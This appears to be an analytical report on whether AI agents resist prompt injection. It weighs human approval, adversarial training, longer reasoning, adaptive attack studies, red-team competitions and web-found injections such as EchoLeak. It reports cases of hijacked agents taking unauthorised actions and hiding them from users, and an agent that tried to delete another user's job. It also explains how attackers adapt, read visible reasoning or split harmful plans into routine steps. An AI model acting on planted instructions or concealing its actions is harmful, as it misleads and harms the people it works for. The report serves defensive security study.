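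Surveys suggest that agents are spreading, mainly in large firms. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey report, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Adoption within any one business function is lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which breaks down the same survey, puts it at 12% in IT, the highest of any function, and 3% in manufacturing. These figures don't show how many of the agents act without review.

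Companies already deploy agents that act unattended, and the change in Claude Code's default makes wider use likely. Most of these actions seem minor and easy to undo, and the consequential ones are a small share of a large total. The evidence is strongest for programming and comes largely from one company's customers. Much less is known about agents that handle other people's mail and money, where mistakes are harder to reverse.

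### Should a person approve every risky step?

A firm could require a person to approve every risky step. Approval can stop the first harmful action as well as later ones, and it doesn't depend on making the model robust. If payments require approval, a hijacked agent can't make one until a person approves it.

People who approve many requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, took the 93% figure as a sign that human review was not working as intended. The acceptance rate alone can't establish that, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would accept nearly all of them.

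In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment without knowing which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers rejected only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the total blocked to 943.

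Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. A programmer guarding her employer's database would probably be more careful. But the decline during sessions is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little at stake at the beginning. There is also reason for caution about the 89%, because the dangerous commands didn't come from an adaptive attacker trying to get past the classifier.

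Even a reviewer who reads every approval prompt may not see the details needed to judge an action. One user in Anthropic's incident log told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. From a prompt that displayed only the job's name, the user couldn't have known whose job it was. A command to upload code may be routine if the destination is private but a serious leak if it is public. A request to pay a familiar supplier $1,900 looks harmless unless it also shows that the account number changed an hour ago, with only an email as evidence. An attacker who has falsified such details may deceive the reviewer as well as the agent.

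Saving the review for the morning doesn't solve the problem either. If the inbox agent makes six tool calls for each of its 200 messages, the log contains 1,200 entries. At 15 seconds each, the clerk would need five hours to read them, and most of the damage would already have happened. Reading only the entries that the agent flagged as doubtful would be faster, but it might miss an attack. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is useful when the agent is uncertain about an honest request, but an attack that redirects the agent may also keep it from asking.

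Frequent approval also removes much of the reason to use an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for permission. An inbox agent saves the firm little if a clerk has to stay at her desk all night to approve its actions. Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes). That figure may overstate the benefit, because the people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive.

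Users who find approval too tedious may switch it off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point skipped permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A rule that requires approval for everything may therefore leave some agents with no review at all. Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring humans to approve every action, arguing that this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its data on users' behaviour support it for routine coding.

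These replies don't show that approval is useless. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests for individual actions, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Plans arrive less often, and they describe what the agent intends to do in terms a person can judge. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they detected an attack, but the rejections suggest that they are paying attention.

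Approval is also valuable when mistakes could have serious consequences. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, auto mode failed to block 17%. Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* often leaves three or four coding sessions running in parallel, but when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf, he checks each review himself.

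For approval to work this way, something has to pick out the few steps that deserve a person's attention. Ordinary software can do this when the criterion is simple, such as whether a payment goes to an account the firm has never used. A rule that recognises a confidential sentence in an otherwise routine email is much harder to write. Meta's "Rule of Two" uses a broader criterion, calling for human supervision when an agent processes untrusted content, has access to private data and can act on the outside world.

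The inbox agent meets all three conditions, but the clerk needn't approve everything it does. The firm could let it pay known accounts automatically and hold every payment to a new or altered account until morning. If there are three such payments a week, the clerk has time to phone each supplier on a number she already has. The call gives her information from outside the agent's inbox, which a fraudster who can only send email cannot change.

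## Do more capable models resist attack?

The clerk has time to phone three suppliers a week, but nobody can check every email the inbox agent reads or every file it opens. For most of the night, the firm depends on how well the model handles hostile text. The third premise of the argument for urgency is that such text can steer the models, and the fourth is that greater capability alone does not end this. Both premises describe current models, so a new generation could make either false.

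A new model may be harder to hijack because it is more capable in general, or because its developer trained it to resist attacks, a practice known as model hardening. If general capability were enough by itself, developers would not need to work on security separately. Early evidence gave little sign that it was. Larger models had been only slightly more robust, if at all, and Zaremba and colleagues cite a comparison in which models trained with more computing power resisted jailbreaks less well.

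### Adversarial training

The standard method of hardening is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss. Adversarial training looks for the most damaging version of each example and adjusts the model to handle that version. In the notation used earlier for worst-case loss, the aim is:

min E[max L(f(t(x)), y)]

The developer chooses the model f to minimize the whole expression, while the attacker chooses a change t from a set T to maximize the loss. T contains only changes that leave the correct output y the same. For the inbox agent, x might be a genuine invoice, y the payment the firm owes, and t the insertion of an instruction to pay twice.

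Finding the worst change for every example takes a lot of computing power. Zaremba and colleagues point to a deeper weakness: the developer has to know T, the set of changes an attacker can make. Researchers can specify which small changes to an image count. With hostile emails, a developer who is shown one can usually work out what the agent should have done with it, but nobody can list them all in advance. Developers therefore train on the attacks they know about while attackers look for others, which Zaremba and colleagues compare to whack-a-mole.

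### More time to reason

Zaremba and colleagues tested whether reasoning for longer helps a model resist attacks it has never trained on. They used two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied only the amount of reasoning. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the right answer plus one. For any fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the attack's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

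A test closer to an agent's work gave similar results. The model had to answer a factual question using a web page, but the researchers had added instructions to the page telling the model to output a certain word. When the model did enough reasoning, the attack stopped working in most settings.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help models resist attack when the rules were ambiguous. In one experiment, an attacking model had up to 25 tries to extract information related to a harmful request, and it usually needed only a few, however long the defending model reasoned. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose from the request. Answering then no longer clearly broke OpenAI's rules, but the automated grader still counted the attack as a success. The researchers attribute these results more to a mismatch between the grader and the rules than to a lack of robustness.

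An owner would face the same difficulty. "Ignore instructions in attachments" is a fairly clear rule for the inbox agent, but "pay only legitimate invoices" requires knowledge the agent may not have. If a fraudster has put a forged purchase order for chairs into the firm's files, the agent can't discover that nobody ordered them just by reasoning for longer.

OpenAI also had forty people try to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, which is a useful improvement but only doubles the attacker's work.

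Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to respond safely. It must be able to separate its input into parts with different authority, there must be rules for it to follow, it must know those rules, and it must apply them correctly to unfamiliar cases. They claim that reasoning helps only with applying the rules. Ye and colleagues later measured role confusion and found that models are unreliable at separating the input.

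Two follow-ups in 2025 found further limits to this result. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested twelve open models. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a set number of tokens or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. However, the prompt had explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the data, and Wu and colleagues think this is the main reason the extra reasoning helped. Longer reasoning did not help the models refuse harmful requests.

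Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning can make a model less secure if an attacker can see it. If every token of reasoning has at least probability p of revealing a secret or containing something else the attacker wants, the probability that this happens at least once in L tokens is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. When p is one in 10,000, this minimum is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, the share of prompt-injection tests in which one model's reasoning contained nothing the attacker wanted fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

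An attack hasn't necessarily succeeded just because it shows up in the model's reasoning. The model may consider a planted instruction and then reject it, and a password leaked in the reasoning does no harm if nobody reads it. But some agents call tools in the middle of their reasoning, so they can act on a mistake before correcting it.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) examined stronger attacks. Images altered to fool another company's model initially succeeded against a version of o1 with vision 46% of the time, and still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suspected that a model can't apply a rule to an input it has already misread. They gave attackers full access to three vision models with different amounts of adversarial training, then added a written warning to the prompt. The warning made the most heavily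 trained model much harder to attack, made little difference to the second and did nothing to protect the model with no adversarial training.

Their results suggest that reasoning multiplies the robustness a model already has but cannot replace it. The threat model was severe because the attackers could use the models' parameters to calculate their attacks. Someone emailing the inbox agent can do that only if the firm uses a model whose parameters are public.

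### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

By late 2025, researchers had published many defences with attack success rates close to zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve of them, with a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The title recalls Goodfellow's point that an attacker has the advantage of adapting to a defence already in place.

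Most of the defences had been tested against either a fixed list of old attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used programs that repeatedly generated an attack, scored the result and revised the attack. Some searched through variations suggested by a language model, and others trained an attacking model through trial and error. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

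The attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker eventually reached the goal, rose above 90% for most of the defences. Two defences that rearranged or marked up the prompt had let through as few as 1% of standard attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four separate detectors that screen for attacks failed in over 90% of cases, and the fourth failed in 71%.

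The result for Meta SecAlign illustrates the problem with training on a fixed set of attacks. The model learned to resist the attacks its developers had prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues compare this to earlier work on images, where training gave meaningful robustness only if the developers kept searching for new worst cases as the model improved. Even then, the protection covered only the kinds of image changes included in the search.

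These success rates overstate the danger from an ordinary criminal. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on the attackers' computing power and gave their search access to the detectors' confidence scores, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. The experiment did not compare weaker models with stronger ones, so it bears on the fourth premise only indirectly. Its main lesson for that premise is that a low attack success rate on a fixed test is poor evidence that a new model has solved the problem.

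In late 2025, people were still better than programs at finding attacks. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all.

### A public competition to hijack agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of another competition, held in late 2025, that compared models directly. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts, or roughly 3%, succeeded. Every model was hijacked at least some of the time, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for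 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In each one, the agent read content the attacker controlled while working on a legitimate task. In one scenario, a user asked for help finding urgent emails, and the attacker wanted the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it.

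The agent also had to avoid mentioning what it had done, because users tend to read an agent's final message and skip the long record of its actions. A program checked whether the harmful action had taken place. In most scenarios, a language model then judged whether the final message gave any sign of the attack.

The concealment requirement lowers the published rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the concealment check. For Claude Opus 4.5, just under a quarter did, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The harmful-action rates are more relevant to an owner whose main concern is losing money, because a payment is just as irreversible if the agent reports it afterward.

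A low attack success rate per attempt can also hide failures across many scenarios. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only one attempt in 200, but competitors eventually broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The protection a low rate provides depends on how many times an attacker can try.

In some respects, the competitors had an easier task than a real attacker would. They could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to cause. A fraudster writing to the inbox agent would have to guess what the other messages said and which tools the agent had. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to this kind of single-step attack. But a patient expert could exceed those rates even with less information, because they average over beginners, early experiments and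 failed ideas, and a small number of skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes.

Dziemian and colleagues compared how often each model was hijacked with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, but the correlation (−0.31) accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between models, and with so few models it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Kimi K2 both scored about 85%, but 8.5% of attacks on Gemini succeeded, compared with 4.8% on Kimi. The more capable Claude models were more robust than the smaller ones, but they may also have had better security training. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

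The organisers switched off extended reasoning, or "thinking", for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the competition can't show how the other models would have done with the extra reasoning that had helped in OpenAI's tests. When the researchers replayed successful attacks against Kimi K2, the attacks worked 30% of the time with thinking on and 35% with it off. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished last even with thinking on.

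Attacks that worked on robust models also worked on many other models. Of the 44 collected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% succeeded against each of the other models, while none of those collected against the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attack that breaks the most robust model may therefore break most of the others.

### Training against an attacker that learns

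The best evidence that developers can make real progress comes from OpenAI. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI used this attacker to search the set T rather than writing the set down itself.

GPT-Red and a group of defending models train by competing against each other. In each round, the training software chooses a task for a defender, such as searching the web or fixing code, and picks one place where an outsider could plausibly have planted text. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the defender send out private data. It can test its attack on the defender repeatedly and revise it before submitting a final version. The software checks that the attack stays within the rules and inserts it into the defender's task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it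 resists and finishes its original job.

The defender can't earn a full reward by refusing to do anything, because it has to finish its job. Refusing everything would make the inbox agent secure but useless. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one type of trick, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses.

OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it used for the corresponding stage of training its recent main models. In the Gray Swan competition's scenarios, GPT-Red found more successful attacks on GPT-5.1 than the human competitors did. It also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

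OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. In a copy of the competition's scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-Red's success rate fell steadily from one model to the next, to below 4% against GPT-5.6. None of the human competitors' attacks worked when the researchers replayed them. On one difficult set of attacks placed in the chat itself, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

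The gains were smaller on the hardest attacks. Wallace and colleagues set aside GPT-Red's most effective attacks and whole types of task for testing, and GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. All the figures are OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because OpenAI has not released GPT-Red. In the most impressive test, GPT-Red had also helped to train GPT-5.6, which may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style in particular. But memorisation alone doesn't easily explain the improvement across unfamiliar tasks. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

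This progress is compatible with the fourth premise, because OpenAI needed a very large training run devoted to robustness, not just general capability, to achieve it. But it does show that models can be hardened to some extent.

### Conflicting results for the newest models

By autumn 2026, the competition's attacks had become much less effective against the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, the company's newest flagship model, as showing that attacks carried over from the competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed had worked 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro.

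These tests replay old attacks, however, as did the tests that made the twelve broken defences look good. Newer attacks gave very different results. In October, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) reported injection success rates of 100% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 and 72.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each task was simple and required one tool call, such as setting a thermostat to a particular temperature, and the planted text called for a different one.

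*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (November 2026) tested models that control physical devices. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the overall attack success rate rose from 72% at the lowest of three reasoning levels to 94% at the highest. The overall rate includes cases in which the user asked for something harmful, and a more capable agent is better at completing such a task, so the rise may not contradict what Zaremba and colleagues found. For prompt injection alone, the rate stayed between 82% and 91% across all the models and settings. Those percentages match 9 and 10 successes out of 11, so the sample was probably very small.

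### Google DeepMind's agent swarm

The study by Kurakin and colleagues, which Google DeepMind released in November, is the most informative test of the fourth premise because it varied the capability of both attacker and defender. The researchers built 100 scenarios in which an agent had tools from two unrelated areas. In one, a user asks for a chemistry tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record blood pressure and heart rate readings. The attacker could add text to the result of the agent's last tool call. An attack counted as successful only if the agent immediately called the tool the attacker wanted, with almost exactly the intended details.

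The attacker was a group of sixteen agents in eight teams. They tested attacks, saw how close each came to succeeding, and shared notes and their best results. Each agent could test 20 attacks, so the group had up to 320 tries per scenario. The researchers switched off the external filters that normally protect Gemini to measure the model alone.

The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attack within the limit.

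| Defending model | Weakest attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 tries | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Strongest attacker, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon was far more robust than Google's earlier models against the same attacker, so resistance does improve over time, at least at some companies. The three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, resisted in only about 1% of scenarios at the full limit, although Kurakin and colleagues note that they do well on ordinary tests of capability. Like the competition results, this suggests that a developer can build a highly capable model without making it robust.

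Capability also helps the attacker. The three weaker Gemini models never successfully attacked Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries, so a test limited to those attackers and that many tries would have shown perfect resistance. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 by the end. Kurakin and colleagues found that models that were better at finding and exploiting software flaws also tended to be better attackers, though they compared only a handful of models.

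A firm that installs an agent today will therefore face attackers who can use next year's models. Unless the firm updates the agent, the agent's resistance to attack will fall.

The study also supports Wu and colleagues' warning about visible reasoning. The attacking model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, succeeded in 8 scenarios when it could read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning and in none when the reasoning was hidden.

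Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should perhaps combine hardening with other protections. These include designs such as CaMeL, which limit what a fooled model can do.

### Is a harmless goal a fair test?

Logging someone's blood pressure by mistake does little harm. A model that follows a planted instruction because the instruction looks harmless might still refuse to wire money to a stranger. If so, the results are weak evidence of the risk that owners face.

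Some evidence suggests that models resist attacks better when the attacker's goals are openly malicious. Kurakin and colleagues tried a version of their attacker on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, an older public test with such goals. It broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of them, whereas the same model had failed in 99 of the 100 new scenarios. But the test conditions also differed. In the AgentDojo test, Gemini's external defences were on, the attacker was a different model, and it had only 25 tries. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from the malicious goals.

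Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether a model ignores instructions from a source with no authority, because a malicious goal would give the model a second reason to refuse. A model that recognises only obvious malice can miss a harmful plan if the attacker divides it into steps that look routine. Listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all normal office tasks, but together they make up a ransomware attack.

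The inbox agent's most dangerous action, updating a supplier's bank details, is of this kind. It is ordinary clerical work, and nothing in the request looks malicious. If the model will follow an instruction in a booking confirmation to log a stranger's blood pressure, the firm has little reason to trust it with an email about a new account number.

The harmless goals made the attacker's job harder in one way, because they had nothing to do with the user's task and a model could use that obvious mismatch to detect the attack. In the Gray Swan competition, by contrast, the harmful action always fitted the work the agent was already doing, as most real fraud would.

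The third premise is that outsiders can steer a model, and the test is a fair measure of that, but it doesn't estimate how often they could steal from one. For that, a tester would need to run the same attacker, with the same number of tries, against harmful goals that look like ordinary work.

### More attacks or more kinds of attack

In November 2026, a claim circulated that training agents on more attacks made them easier to hijack. It appeared in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), an article on the news site Help Net Security about a paper by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, who built a training system called PIPETTE.

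The claim rests on a narrow experiment. According to Zorz, the researchers used two existing attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on the smaller one failed on 11.

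The comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't show that training made either worse than the original. The collections also came from different programs and differed in more than size. Simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model on all 40 tasks. With so few tasks, the gap could be partly luck, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four versions of the experiment.

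The researchers' explanation is still plausible. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, it tends to repeat the trick in new words. Thousands of such attacks may cover only a small part of T, and a model trained on them learns to defend against that part. OpenAI saw the same tendency when it trained an attacker against a single defender. PIPETTE gives the attack program an extra reward for finding a new type of attack and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who kept revising their attacks for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

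The attacks that still work after good training may be the hardest to recognise. *SecPO* (2026) describes another method of adversarial training, which cut the success of adaptive attacks on the open model Qwen3.6-27B by about a factor of ten. The remaining successes resembled social engineering, the kind of manipulation con artists use. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on one test, the agent also finished the user's real task. One planted text presented extra, insecure code as a project requirement, and the agent wrote it along with the repair the user had asked for. The inbox agent could fail in the same way by paying the correct invoice and also adding a new payee to the list of suppliers because the email described this as part of the procedure.

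## Who attacks agents, and how often must they succeed?

The second premise of the argument for urgency is that agents read content attackers can write, and that some attackers will find an attack worth trying. The first part is plainly true of any agent that reads email or web pages. The second part is a claim about criminals, but nearly all the attacks described so far came from researchers or people competing for prizes.

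### Criminals have easier methods

Security practitioners were making this objection before agents became common. At a research seminar in 2022, people from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. An attacker can use a gradient to find which small change to an input will increase a model's error most, and many of the best-known attacks on image classifiers rely on this.

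Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also examined data from a security company whose software used machine learning to recognise phishing sites. In July 2022, the software was unsure about some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found decades-old tricks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a later review, lists blurring, cropping and misspelling.

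Apruzzese and colleagues explain this with economics. An attacker takes the route to the goal that needs the fewest resources, and a deployed system includes more than its model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block attacks that depend on huge numbers of tries. The researchers conceded that they could not prove no real attacker computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still makes much the same argument about software that detects network intrusions, noting that outsiders cannot see inside the model or query it freely.

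*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) calculates when robustness is worth the loss of accuracy. In the calculation, A is a model's accuracy, s is the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy it would lose by becoming robust. The paper assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that attacks give the robust model no more trouble than other inputs. If a successful attack does no more harm than an ordinary error, robustness is worthwhile only when z is less than sA. A model with 95% accuracy should therefore give up less than one percentage point of accuracy if 1% of its inputs are attacks. Since most companies face few attacks and robust training is expensive, Raff and colleagues advised most of them against it.

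They made an exception for attacks that cost far more than ordinary errors. For example, someone who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. The inbox agent could fall under this exception. It makes an ordinary mistake on one message in 10,000, and each mistake costs $300. Suppose attacks also make up one message in 10,000, and each successful attack costs the firm $1,900. If every attack works, the firm loses about $13,900 a year to fraud, and it should prefer a robust model even if that model makes seven times as many ordinary mistakes. If only one attack in 200 works, the firm loses about $70 a year and has little reason to prefer the robust model.

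Evidence that criminals avoid sophisticated mathematics does not suggest that agents are safe, because prompt injection requires none. Li and colleagues found that the crudest planted posts worked best, and criminals who prefer old, simple tricks could write such posts. The economic part of the objection still applies to agents. A fraudster who makes a good living by deceiving clerks has no reason to learn to deceive their agents until the agents are easier or more profitable targets.

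### Planted instructions on the public web

Several companies have looked for real attacks. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for phrases common in prompt injections, used a Gemini model to flag matches that looked out of place, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection.

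Google attributed most of the real injections it found to individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, and some businesses wanted assistants to recommend them over competitors. Others tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data or delete files, though Google thought the deletion attempt was unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

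Google did not publish the number of malicious pages, so the 32% could represent a handful or thousands. It also did not measure whether any agent obeyed them. The attackers may seem unskilled partly because the search looked for well-known phrases, which would miss most attackers who used other wording. The archive leaves out most social media and cannot include private email, which is where someone would attack the inbox agent.

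*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attempts with a clearer criminal purpose. A scam page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained hidden instructions for any AI ad reviewer to approve it. Other pages were designed to make agents buy a subscription, delete a database or recommend a phishing site that imitated a betting company. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of an attack like the one on the glasses page fooling a working ad checker.

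*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes examples that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. Two involved payments. One gave agents detailed directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and the other directed them to a Stripe donation link. Sewani considers the first ready to use in an attack because its details are so specific. Those details show what the attacker wanted, but Sewani reports no agent that obeyed and no money lost.

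Some of Sewani's other examples look less threatening. One asks for a poem about corn. He classifies another as an attempt to steal an access key, but it mentions a "flag", the usual word for the prize in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of a puzzle. He takes the templates shared between sites as a sign of organised tooling, but people copying the same example from a blog would also produce matching templates. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers both the Google and Forcepoint reports, notes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

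All these pages were real attempts to attack agents, but none of the three reports documents a loss. Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger. But firms that use agents may mistake successful attacks for ordinary errors and never report them.

There are also signs that criminals are preparing for attacks. Tarre (2026) reports in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that the security company Proofpoint saw criminals advertising prompt-injection tools on closed forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The advertisements suggest that the sellers expect customers, but they don't prove that the tools work or that anyone has bought them.

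### EchoLeak and LiteLLM

The best-known attack on an office assistant, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), was a demonstration disclosed by the security company Aim Security in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and files. An attacker could send an employee an email containing planted instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email together with confidential material and leak some of that material to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

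The EchoLeak demonstration showed that prompt injection can work on a major commercial product, Copilot, as well as on experimental agents. The attacker needed only the ability to send an email. There is no known loss from EchoLeak.

In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. LiteLLM is a free library that developers use to connect their programs, including agents, to different companies' models. The malicious versions collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed them.

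The attackers poisoned ordinary software, a well-established way to steal credentials, and did not need to fool a model. Apruzzese and colleagues would have predicted this. The attackers did not use agents as a tool or target them the way Copilot was targeted, though the keys of an agent running on an affected computer could have been stolen along with everything else there. The case is therefore poor evidence that criminals have started hijacking agents, but it does show that a thief can obtain an agent's privileges without sending it any messages.

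### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even a very low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The formula for a leak in a model's reasoning applies here too. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the Gray Swan competition, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker has a 39% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and a 90% chance after about 460. If the success rate were ten times lower, the attacker would need about ten times as many attempts for the same chance. The extra attempts are a serious obstacle if each takes an hour of skilled work, but not if a program writes and sends malicious emails automatically.

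Real attempts differ from this simple model in at least two ways. First, some targets are harder than others. Suppose half of all firms have agents that nobody can hijack, and attacks on the other half succeed 1% of the time. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but 460 attempts on a randomly chosen firm now have only about a 50% chance of at least one success, because half the time the firm's agents can't be hijacked.

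The competition's results suggest that targets vary in this way. If the competitors had spread their 272,000 attempts evenly, each model would have faced roughly 500 in each scenario. At a uniform success rate of 0.5%, they would have broken Claude Opus 4.5 in about 92% of scenarios. They actually broke it in 13 of 37, or 35%. The attempts were probably not spread evenly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many scenarios were much harder than average.

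Second, attackers learn from earlier tries. In Google DeepMind's study, Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks by a copy of itself in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries. If every try had the same chance of success, it should have resisted in about 74% of scenarios (0.87^(320/150)) after 320 tries. They observed only 66%.

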